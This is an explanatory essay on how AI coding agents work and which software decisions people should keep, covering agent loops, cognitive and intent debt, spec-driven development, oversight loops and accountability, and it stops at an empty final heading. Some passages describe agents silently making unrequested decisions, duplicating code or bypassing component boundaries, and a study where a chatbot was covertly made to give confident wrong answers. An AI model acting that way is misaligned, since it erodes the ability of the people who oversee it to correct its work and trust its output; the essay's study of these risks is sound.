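# AI coding agents and human understanding of software: which engineering decisions people should keep

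## What coding agents decide when they write software

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Examples include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Earlier AI programming assistants mostly answered questions or suggested a few lines of code, and a programmer decided what to do with each suggestion. An agent can turn a one-sentence request into working software, deciding many details that the user didn't specify. Some of these choices are trivial, such as the name of a variable, but others are engineering decisions, meaning choices among workable alternatives that determine how a system behaves or how people can later change it. Software engineers disagree about which of these decisions people should keep making.

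### How a coding agent works

Commercial coding agents are large programs, and several of their makers keep the source code private, but the core mechanism is small. Valente (2026) documented it in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* by building a minimal agent, Ark, whose main loop is 18 lines of Python.

A user describes the task in ordinary language. The agent's software combines this request with standing instructions, which list the tools the model may use and the form its replies must take, and sends the text to a large language model. This text includes none of the code. The model replies with a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, opening a file, searching for a phrase or running the tests. The software runs the tool, adds the output to a record and sends the whole record back, because the model keeps no memory between messages. The record includes more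 of the codebase as the rounds continue. The model breaks the task into smaller steps, writes edits, runs the tests and uses the failures to revise its edits. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete or when it reaches a fixed limit on the number of rounds. In Ark the result is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. In a working team it is usually a pull request, a proposed code change that goes to a reviewer before anyone merges it into the shared codebase.

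Much of what a coding agent decides depends on its harness, which is engineers' word for everything around the model that governs how it builds software: instructions, tools, rules, tests and other checks. Early in Ark's development, the model sometimes wrote patches for files it had never opened, so Valente added an instruction to read every file before changing it. A harness often includes a context file, such as AGENTS.md, which is kept in the repository and gives agents standing instructions. Some harnesses also have a planning mode, in which the agent writes a plan for a person to review before coding starts.

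The basic loop has no step for asking the user about something the request left out. Ark's model can only list files, read a file, search, run tests or finish. Commercial agents can ask questions, but how often they do depends on the model and the harness.

### What one request leaves open

Suppose the manager of a group of medical clinics gives an agent access to the clinics' software and types, "Let patients book appointments online." The request is reasonable, but it leaves out many details that a program has to specify.

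One such decision is when a slot stops being available. Two patients might open the booking page at nine o'clock and both see a free appointment at 10:30. The system could hold the slot for five minutes while whoever clicked first completes the form. It could leave the slot open to both and refuse whoever finishes second. Or it could accept both, since a clinic may overbook on purpose to make up for patients who do not turn up. All three would satisfy the manager's request, but they differ in which patient loses out and what the receptionist has to deal with at 10:30. If the manager has not thought about it, the agent chooses, because the code has to do something.

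These decisions come up at every level of the work, from what the software is for to how it runs day to day.

| Kind of decision | What it settles | A choice the booking request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and requirements | What the software does, and for whom | Can new patients book, or only registered ones? |
| Quality targets | How fast, reliable and accessible the system must be | How many people must be able to book at once on the day flu vaccinations open? |
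| Architecture and interfaces | The main parts and how they exchange information | Is booking part of the patient-records system or a separate service connected to it? |
| Data model | What the system stores, and in what form | Does an appointment reserve a doctor, a room or both? |
| Security | Who may see or change what | Can a parent see a sixteen-year-old's appointments? |
| Dependencies | Which outside code and services the system relies on | Which company sends the reminders, and so receives patients' phone numbers? |
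| Internal code | How the code inside each part fits together | Does one function work out the free slots, or does each screen have its own version? |
| Tests | Which behaviour automated checks cover | Does any test try two bookings of the same slot at the same moment? |
| Deployment | How a new version reaches its users | Do all clinics switch on the same day, or one clinic first? |
| Operations | Who watches the running system and repairs it | Who receives an alert when bookings stop at two in the morning? |

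The existing code settles some of these choices. If the clinics already send email through one company, an agent that has read the code will probably use that company again. The open choices differ widely in criticality, which combines how uncertain a decision is with how hard it would be to change later. A programmer can merge two versions of a slot calculation in an afternoon, but changing what an appointment reserves is much harder once the system holds two years of appointments.

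People often do not notice that an agent has made a choice. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) write that agents "silently fill in these details" unless something in the process prevents it, and they give an invented example in which even a written plan does not help. A programmer building a website to manage an academic conference asks an agent to control who can see what on each paper's page. The agent's plan includes a line about hiding reviewers' names from authors. The programmer would also have wanted authors' names hidden from reviewers, but the plan is long, approving it is the easiest thing to do, and nothing in it presents the matter as a choice. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) likewise observes that current AI systems accept underspecified prompts and produce plausible results that may not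 match what people meant.

A human programmer given the manager's sentence would also fill in gaps, but might ask about overbooking and would probably remember later that there had been a decision to make.

### Specifications, reasons and three kinds of debt

Software teams have long had ways to make such choices explicit. A specification states what the software must do and under which constraints. For the clinics, it might require that no two patients hold the same slot and that blind patients can use the page with a screen reader. A system's architecture is its division into parts, the interfaces between them, and the other structural choices that are hard to change.

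Neither of these gives the rationale, meaning the team's reasons for a decision, including the alternatives it rejected and the assumptions it made. Kasibatla and colleagues draw on an established notation that breaks a rationale into questions, options and criteria. In the clinics' case, the question is when a slot stops being available, the options are to hold it, give it to the faster patient or overbook, and the criteria might include fairness to patients and the number of missed appointments. A team can preserve the rationale in a decision record, a short, versioned document that states one decision, its context and its consequences. Programmers often call this an ADR, for architectural decision record.

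When this work isn't done, engineers call the result debt, because the problems come later and tend to grow. Technical debt, the oldest of the terms, means shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder, such as three slightly different versions of the slot calculation. Storey describes two other kinds. Cognitive debt is the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to change it safely. The clinics have this debt if nobody on the team can explain why a cancelled slot sometimes fails to reappear. Intent debt consists of goals, constraints and reasons that were never written down or are out of date. If the clinics keep every Friday afternoon free for emergencies, and only the head receptionist knows it, an agent has no way to find out.

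Some researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean reduced mental effort in individuals, which they measure as lower neural engagement while a person works with an AI system. Storey uses it to mean a condition of a whole team that builds up over the life of a project. One can occur without the other. An engineer may think hard about every request and still have little idea how the resulting system works, because the agent has produced more code than anyone has had time to read.

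### How much code agents write

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. This figure is probably low because it counts only lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

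*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that leading engineers at both companies had stopped writing code by hand. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it.

These companies build the models they use and are unlikely to be typical. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The broadest figures are in *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report from GitHub, the site where programmers develop much of the world's software. More than 40% of the pull requests on the site in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests in one month, roughly six times the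 March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Reviewers may still rewrite or reject these drafts.

Agents can also finish much longer tasks than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, mostly by paying experts to attempt it. It then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could finish tasks that take a person about four minutes. By November 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take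 a person about a working week, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A week of work on METR's measure differs from a week of work like the clinic manager's because METR's tasks have mostly been self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check, while the booking request has no agreed criteria until someone supplies them. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*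 (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Similarly, in Anthropic's account of its own engineers, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them.

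### Three views and the questions that divide them

Engineers can accept all of these figures and still disagree about which decisions people should keep. Some think people should decide and understand both the design and the code, no matter how much of the code an agent types. Others think people should decide the specification and the architecture and let agents write the code within those limits. A third group thinks people should set the goals and accept or reject the results, leaving the rest to agents.

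They differ on four questions. How much understanding do people lose when an agent writes the code, and does the loss matter if an agent can also explain and repair it? How well do agents design software, and how much do their early choices, such as what an appointment reserves, constrain later code? Which reasons must someone write down, and can an agent write them, or does a record help only when the person who made the decision writes it? Can tests and automated review replace a person who understands the system, given that a person or an agent must think of the two patients and the 10:30 slot before any test can check for them?

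## The case for people understanding the design and the code

The oldest argument for this view predates coding agents by four decades. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers' main product is a theory, by which he meant their own knowledge of how the program handles some part of the world. He considered the code and documents secondary. If he was right, a team that accepts finished code from an agent does not get the theory with it.

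### Programs as theories

Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other cases like them. Naur thought that nobody could write down rules for recognising these similarities, just as nobody can for recognising a face or a tune.

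Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of it deals with, and why each piece is the way it is. When someone wants a change, they can also see which existing features it resembles, and so where it belongs. Suppose the clinics decide to offer group vaccination sessions. A session could be an appointment with thirty patients, or a doctor's shift that patients join. A programmer could make either version pass the same tests, but one may fit the existing design while the other needs special cases all over the code. According to Naur, only someone with the theory can tell which one fits, and a program decays as it collects changes that don't.

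His evidence is two cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. In one, a group that had written a successful compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, agreed to help a second group extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and a written discussion of the design. It still proposed several major additions that would have destroyed the design's simplicity and made no use of facilities discussed at length in the documentation. Each time, the first group saw the problem at once and suggested a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

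The other case is a system for monitoring factories, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and guidance from the producer, but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group cleared up easily.

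Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive only by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. He thought it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and he advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem again from scratch.

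Two cases are weak evidence for such a strong claim. They show that good documentation failed particular groups, and Naur made no controlled comparison. His argument about rules also predates systems that learn to recognise similarities from examples, as language models do, so it is a stronger objection to relying on documents than to relying on agents. But a coding agent that starts each task by reading the repository and its context file is in a similar position to the second group in the compiler case, and it may also make additions that work but are misplaced.

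### How a team loses the theory

Storey applies Naur's idea to teams that use AI. In her model, a software system consists of people's goals for it, its code, and their shared understanding of it. Each has its own form of debt, and debt in one can increase debt in the others.

| Debt | Where it lives | How it builds up | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Developers take shortcuts to deliver sooner | Cognitive debt, because messy code is harder to understand |
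| Cognitive | People | The code changes faster than the team comes to understand it | Technical debt, because people who misunderstand a system change it badly; intent debt, because they can't write down reasons they don't know |
| Intent | Specifications, tests and other records | Nobody records the goals, constraints and reasons, or the records go out of date | Cognitive debt, because people can't learn what the system is for |

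AI may reduce technical debt, since agents can tidy code and write tests. Storey expects cognitive debt to rise at the same time, because programmers can accept a function from an agent without working out what it should do. Writing it themselves, even messily, would have given them at least a partial understanding of it. Intent debt can be impossible to fix later, because a team can clean up code at any time but people forget why they made a decision.

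Programmers also used to learn about code by having to coordinate changes to it. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that changing a colleague's storage code usually meant reading it, asking questions and perhaps consulting another team that depended on it. Ronacher thinks much of this slowness was waste, but that some of it helped people on a project maintain a shared understanding of it.

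Storey's example is a student team in her entrepreneurship course building a product over one semester. Around week eight they stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code. When Storey talked with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together, and they had not written the reasons down. This example illustrates her model but can't confirm it. Storey acknowledges that the code may also have been messy, and students in a hurry got stuck in their own projects long before coding agents existed.

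She lists several signs that a team has cognitive debt:

- People are reluctant to change the system because they don't trust their understanding of it.
- A change has effects that its author did not expect.
- Newcomers take a long time to become useful, because the documents explain what the code does but not why, and colleagues can't fill the gap.
- Team members lose track of who knows what, and turn to an AI model instead of each other.
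- Only one or two people really understand the system, and the others worry about what will happen if they leave.

Intent debt has different symptoms. The system's behaviour drifts from what its owners expect, and sometimes a customer is the first to notice. People gradually forget constraints that only a few of them knew, such as a privacy rule. Agents need long clarification, or they return solutions that are technically correct but don't serve the intended purpose.

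Storey suggests that teams require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, and that developers explain to one another code they did not write. She is wary of having AI write the explanations, because a team can then have complete documentation and still not understand its system. Some readers, including Michael Würsch, objected that the problem she describes is poor engineering discipline, which good specifications and reviews would prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI has changed the incentives by making it so easy to add to a system that even a disciplined team must deliberately slow down to keep up with its own code.

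### Handing over the task or the judgement

Storey explains the loss of understanding with a distinction from psychology. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. People who offload give a task to a tool but keep reasoning about the result, while people who surrender adopt the tool's answer with little or no scrutiny. A programmer at the clinics offloads when she decides that an unfinished booking should hold its slot for five minutes, asks an agent to write the code, and checks that the code does this. She surrenders when the agent picks the rule, the tests pass, and she approves the change without realizing there was a decision to make. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) thinks most software engineers move from offloading to surrender without noticing.

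Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all. People solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

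In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 46% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to it scored 71% on the puzzles where it gave correct answers and about 32% where it gave wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer they followed it four times out of five. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A thirty-second limit in the second experiment lowered scores but did not change the pattern. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group.

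Storey thinks the extra confidence helps explain why teams fail to notice cognitive debt. That is plausible, but the experiments were very different from software development. Participants solved short puzzles with a 2024 model that the researchers had deliberately made unreliable. Shaw and Nave also counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender. Some participants may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves, since people working alone got more than half the answers wrong.

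Programmers have an advantage over these participants because they can run the code, and the third experiment suggests that feedback helps. But they don't get quick feedback on every decision. A crash may show up within minutes, while the clinics might take months to discover that an appointment should have reserved a room as well as a doctor. Experiments on how well programmers understand AI-written code provide more direct evidence.

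### Reasons to stay in the code

Some people who argue for this view build agents themselves. Mario Zechner, who created the Pi agent framework, worries in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026) about how fast small design errors accumulate. People also duplicate functions and add needless layers, but a person can write only so much code in a day, and the errors eventually annoy someone enough to fix them. Agents can write 20,000 lines in a few hours, and they repeat an error until somebody notices it and writes an instruction against it. If nobody is reading the code, the first sign of trouble may be a new feature that the agents can't add.

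Zechner also argues that an agent always makes decisions locally, without having seen other agents' work or read the whole codebase, so it duplicates existing code. As the codebase grows, the agent's searches find a smaller share of the relevant code, so he doubts that agents can clean up the code afterwards. He estimates that two people with agents can make their software as complex within weeks as a large company's becomes over years.

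He advises people to write by hand whatever gives the system its overall shape, including the architecture and the interfaces, and to let agents generate no more code each day than people can review. The slower pace gives people time to understand what they are building and to decide that they don't need a feature. He is happy to delegate work if the agent can do it without understanding the full system and can check its own results, or if nobody's life or income depends on the outcome, as long as a person makes the final judgement.

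Zechner admits that his evidence for the damage is anecdotal. His claims about agents may also become outdated quickly, since he made them in March 2026 and agents could finish much longer tasks by November. But the benefits he sees in people writing code do not depend on the agents' weaknesses. A better agent would make fewer errors, but its users would also have fewer occasions to look at the code and learn how it works.

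*What Is Code?*, an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, gives another reason for people to keep writing code. It says that people often think deeply about code only while they are writing it, and that reviewing generated code is no substitute. A programming language forces decisions that English lets people skip. For example, whoever turns "Hold the slot for five minutes" into code has to decide when the five minutes begin, whether reloading the page restarts them, and what happens if they run out while a patient is typing a phone number. An agent would make these decisions too, but the person who asked for the feature might never learn about them.

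Writing some of the code also shows people where a design is fragile. If a programmer can't add a small feature without breaking something else, an agent will probably struggle in the same place. Programmers can find these weak points without writing most of the code, by writing the first example of a pattern and letting agents produce the rest.

In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) argues that "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." When software loses money or hurts someone, he writes, a person has to answer for it, because an AI system can't pay a fine or go to prison. His title contradicts Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said in 2026 that coding is solved, according to Studdert (2026), in *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners*. Ewerlöf replies that most of the cost of software lies in keeping it secure,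 reliable and easy to maintain, rather than in writing it.

Ewerlöf would let people skip reading the code for personal software, prototypes and throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check. He also exempts cyberattacks, where the attacker wants the software to do harm. For other software, he thinks the effort people put into understanding code should depend on how many users a failure would affect, how far it could spread and how soon someone would notice. A bug that shows patients each other's appointments is more urgent than one in the page that prints the clinics' staff rota, which can wait until Monday.

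Still, people are often accountable for things they don't understand in detail. The clinic manager is accountable for the booking system without having read any of its code, and relies on others who have. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (September 2026), Osmani withdrew his earlier advice to review every line of generated code. He still wants some review of every change and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but he accepts that agents can do some of the reading. Accountability is a good reason for someone to understand the system, but it doesn't determine who that should be or how much of the code they need to know.

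### Nobody ever understood the whole system

Critics answer that nobody ever had this kind of understanding of large systems. Sean Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, points out that big technology companies regularly end up with code that nobody knows, sometimes because a few people resigned at the wrong time. He has taken over such codebases himself, following one operation from start to finish and then working outwards with careful changes until he could work on the code effectively. He argues that even the people who stay have a partly wrong theory of the program. In *Nobody knows how large software products work*, he observes that sometimes nobody in a company can say whether a certain type of user has access to a certain feature until someone investigates.

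Goedecke's experience seems to conflict with Naur's claim that a new team can't revive a dead program from its text. Naur did predict that a revived theory would differ from the original and might not match the code everywhere. Goedecke answers that everyone in a large company works with a partly wrong theory anyway. Both agree that rebuilding a theory takes time, which matters if the booking system is down and patients are waiting.

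Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) extends the objection to technology in general. It retells a story from the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, who heard a sociologist at a conference complain that fewer than 20% of Americans know how their telephone works. Bucciarelli began to wonder whether anyone does, since a phone call depends on routing algorithms, satellites, repair crews, corporate finance and regulation. The post concludes that AI will worsen people's knowledge of complex systems, but that this knowledge was always partial.

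Simon Wardley, whose views the post discusses, accepts that no individual understands everything, but he thinks the danger is that nobody will understand some parts. An executive who never looks at code depends on managers and senior developers who can read it, and somebody in that chain understands each part or could work it out again. If developers let a language model write their part, there may be nobody in the chain who understands it. Wardley doesn't think the model can replace that understanding, because it can only produce a plausible explanation of code it has already written.

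Storey gives a similar reply. She agrees that no single person needs to understand a whole system, and cites research from 1988 that found the same in large projects. Teams could change their software safely because they understood enough of it between them. At the clinics, one programmer might know the patient records and another the reminders, and each would know when to ask the other. If an agent writes the code that connects the records to the reminders, each programmer may assume the other understands it. Storey thinks AI lets such gaps build up faster and makes them harder to detect.

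Her reply answers the objection, but it also weakens the case for understanding all of the code. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers. They argue that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code. A team might therefore still understand how the parts of a system fit together while reading much less of the code inside them. Storey accepts that a team may not need to understand the implementation details, and she leaves open how much cognitive debt is acceptable. Naur asked for more, since he held that a programmer who has the theory of a program can justify every part of its text.

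## The case for people deciding the architecture and agents writing the code

If a team can understand a system without reading most of its code, people may need to make only the decisions that shape it. Supporters of this view want people to settle the specification, choose the architecture and set the rules that agents must follow. Agents would then write the code, and people would look inside a component only when they had a reason to. The clinics' team would decide whether an appointment reserves a doctor, a room or both, but not how the code works out which slots are free.

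### What one focus group agreed on

Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, report a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software design, in July 2026. They recorded the discussion, and one of them sorted the transcript by topic. All three checked the results against their notes, and five participants confirmed the findings. The participants strongly agreed that people should make architectural decisions, that a person should be accountable for the system, and that people should write the rules that bind agents.

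Participants were happy for an agent to list and compare options for the architecture, but they wanted a person to choose, because the way a system divides into parts determines how its owners can develop it later. They also pointed out that an AI system doesn't know a team's skills or a company's goals. For example, a separate booking service might look like the better design but be a mistake if the only programmer at the clinics who can run one retires in the spring. A company could write such facts down for the agent, so this reason may become weaker over time. One participant also worried that an architect who accepts an agent's working solution may never learn what else was possible.

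Participants rejected "the AI did it" as an excuse. One said that whoever lets an agent do the practical work must check that work and be ready to explain why it went into production. Another, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish."

The participants' rules cover which technologies a company allows and how its developers work. One participant described a document of such rules that only people may edit. It has to be short and precise because it governs both the human developers and the agents. *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026) discusses a less strict team at OpenAI, which built a product of over a million lines without typing any code by hand. When its agent struggled, the team worked out what the harness lacked, such as a guardrail or a document, and had the agent write it. A person can still decide on a rule that an agent types, so who types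 it may matter less than the participants thought.

The discussion is more useful for the reasons participants gave than as a survey of opinion. People who attend a conference on software design are likely to value architecture, and the organisers had chosen "tasks that remain fundamentally human" as a topic in advance, so the discussion started from the premise that such tasks exist. Of the eighteen participants who filled in a questionnaire, twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Only five rated themselves as proficient or expert in architecture, and five used AI tools only occasionally.

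### Which decisions need a person

Participants wanted people to look most closely at the most critical decisions, meaning those that are both uncertain and hard to change. The decision about what an appointment reserves is highly critical, because it is hard to change later and the clinics may not yet know how they will use their rooms. The wording of a reminder is also uncertain, but anyone can change it in a minute. The format of patient numbers would be hard to change, but there is little to decide if the records system already fixes it.

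Participants also considered how much damage a mistake could do, and they became more cautious as a change got closer to real users. A mistake that is easy to fix in the code can still do lasting damage. If an agent writes a rule that lets parents see a sixteen-year-old's appointments, a programmer can correct the rule in minutes but can't undo what the parents have learned. A team that considered only uncertainty and how hard the code would be to change might leave this decision to the agent.

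Criticality can also apply to whole components. One participant thought people could remain responsible for a component without knowing how it works inside, as long as it is well contained and they can measure its properties from outside. For example, the clinics' reminder service might receive an appointment and a phone number and send one message the day before. The team can count how many messages arrive and how many go to patients who have cancelled. If the numbers are good, nobody needs to read the code, and if they get worse, an agent can rewrite the code without touching the rest of the system.

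This works only if the team measures the right things and the boundary holds. Delivery figures could look good while the service stored every patient's phone number in an unprotected file. An agent might also ignore the boundary and take phone numbers directly from the patient database because that is quicker. The OpenAI team enforced its boundaries with structural tests and linters, which are programs that check code against fixed rules. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, infers that people can trust agents with more code only if they restrict how agents may build it. She notes that OpenAI has an interest in the project's success and didn't explain in its account how the team verified what the product did.

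Some participants in the focus group accepted proposals they did not fully understand if a mistake could do only limited damage, while others insisted on understanding every decision.

### Writing the specification first

One participant found that an agent given a one-line prompt "starts doing weird stuff" because it makes assumptions the participant doesn't share, so the participant begins with a detailed plan. Spec-driven development formalizes this habit by having people and agents agree on a written specification before an agent writes any code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, a set of tools for working this way.

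The full procedure in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* has nine steps. At the clinics, it might go like this:

1. The team writes a "constitution" of principles for the whole project, such as a rule that every page must work with a screen reader. The agent evaluates all later steps against it.
2. Someone describes what online booking should do and why, without choosing technologies, and the agent expands this into a specification.
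3. The agent asks about anything unclear, such as what happens when two patients want the same slot, and adds the answers to the specification.
4. The team chooses the technologies and the architecture, perhaps a separate booking service, and the agent writes the design documents.
5. The agent draws up a checklist for judging whether the specification is complete, clear and consistent. A reviewer ticks each item once satisfied.
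6. The agent breaks the design into tasks and puts them in order.
7. The agent looks for conflicts and gaps across the specification, plan and tasks. It reports them but doesn't fix them.
8. The agent carries out the tasks, after asking whether to go ahead if any checklist items remain unticked.
9. The agent compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for anything missing. The team repeats the last two steps until the agent finds no more gaps.

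People make most of their decisions in the first five steps. For smaller features, GitHub offers a shorter path that skips the constitution, the questions, the checklist and the search for conflicts. On this path, the agent may again decide by itself which of the two patients gets the 10:30 slot.

Kiro's *Specs*, the documentation for Amazon's coding tool, describes a simpler procedure with three phases: requirements, design and tasks. The requirements include conditions for accepting the result, such as "Given a free slot, when a patient opens the form, then the system holds the slot for five minutes." A person normally approves each phase before the next begins. For features the team already understands well, an option called Quick Spec produces all three documents without stopping for approval.

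Teams also differ in what they do with a specification afterwards. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels. At the simplest level, people write a specification for one task and stop using it when the task is done. At the next level, they keep it and update it whenever the feature changes. At the most ambitious level, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it.

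There is little evidence that any of this improves the software. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, including eight who make spec-driven tools, and on online discussions and 266 public code repositories. Most practitioners found agents more reliable with a specification, but couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. One team posted that spec-driven work took about twice as long as working without it and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what an AI model costs to run. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that its code was any better.

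Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mainly from people working out what they want before they delegate, rather than from the agent reading a document. That would support leaving the specification to people, although a short conversation in an agent's planning mode might then work as well as nine steps.

People find it hard to keep the specification separate from the code. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of specifications, and estimate from this that 78% include details of how to build the software, although Spec Kit and another popular tool tell users to put these elsewhere. Practitioners added such details when they thought an agent couldn't manage without them, or when the agent couldn't know how the company's internal services worked. Some people who delegate most of the code also write a little themselves. One focus-group participant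 builds the first feature or two of a new system by hand, so that the agent has an example to follow.

### In, on and outside the loop

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), published on Martin Fowler's website, separates two cycles of work. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, see what it does for them and revise the idea. The "how loop" produces the designs, code and tests that the software needs. People will run the why loop because they want the result, but their involvement in the how loop can vary.

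Suppose two screens at the clinics show different free slots because an agent wrote the calculation twice. A person *in the loop* reads the code and removes the duplicate. A person *on the loop* changes the harness, perhaps by adding a check for duplicate calculations, so that agents stop making this mistake. A person *outside the loop* tells the agent that the screens disagree and leaves it to find out why.

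Morris thinks people should work "on the loop", a position between inspecting every line and staying out of the loop entirely. Agents write code faster than anyone can read it, so people who inspect every line hold up the work. But people who stay out tend to neglect the code's structure, and agents are also slower and more expensive to run in a messy codebase.

This arrangement depends on the quality of the harness. One focus-group participant said that people who build applications with an agent and never think about architecture still get one from whoever built the harness. But another said that nobody knows how to test a harness except by judging its output. Van Heesch and colleagues consider this unreliable, since the output may be good only because the task was easy or the model was capable.

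People may not stay on the loop for every kind of work either. Morris expects agents to recommend improvements to their own harness, and teams to approve some automatically as they gain confidence. For standard, frequently repeated work, this might look much like people staying outside the loop. In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, which draws on talks, essays and research papers, De La Cruz (2026) expects that, at least in the near term, agents will keep working within limits that accountable people set.

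### Someone has to answer for failures

As agents improve, people have less reason to correct the agents' designs. But even a very good agent will sometimes produce software that fails, and someone has to be accountable for the failure. Ewerlöf argued from this that people must understand the code. The focus group drew a weaker conclusion, that the accountable person can leave the coding to an agent but must make the important decisions and check the work.

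Being accountable for a system isn't the same as designing it, and companies often pay for faults that none of their managers could have seen. But it makes more sense to blame people for a failure if they had a real chance to prevent it. Someone who decides that two patients can never hold the same slot, and won't release the system until a test confirms it, has some control over double bookings. Punishing a person who only signs a form on release day will do little to improve the next system, because that person has very little control over such faults.

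A focus-group participant doubted that anyone would accept one person being responsible for a huge system. With agents, one architect can direct work that used to take a whole team, but may not be able to check it all. The participant thought the AI's supplier could instead pay for any damage, as the maker of a self-driving car might, or the company using the AI could employ enough people to oversee the system properly.

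If the supplier paid, people harmed by the software would have someone to compensate them. But many failures start with something the customer asked for or forgot to mention, and the supplier can't know, for example, that the clinics keep Friday afternoons free for emergencies. A company that expected the supplier to pay for the company's own mistakes would also have less reason to employ people to prevent them. Employing more people fits better with having people decide the architecture. Each person could be responsible for a few components and their connections, although the company would then save less money by using agents.

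Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses StrongDM, a security company where agents write and test the code and no person reviews it, an arrangement known as a software factory. According to the essay, the law doesn't settle whether the engineers who designed the architecture, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product would be liable if an error nobody had seen made the software fail. Customers have no accepted standard for judging software that only agents have tested, and sellers still use the disclaimers they used when people reviewed the code. A seller could instead offer a warranty based on how thoroughly agents had tested the product, but nobody has done so. Insurers don't know how to price the risk, and investors would see the seller as volunteering for liability.

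StrongDM's engineers still write the specifications and design the system, so according to the essay, keeping those decisions does not make it clear who is responsible for the code. The essay may overstate the problem, since customers have a contract with the company that sold the software and could bring a claim against that company. But if they had to show that the company was careless, a court would need some idea of how much human checking was enough.

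### What a specification leaves open

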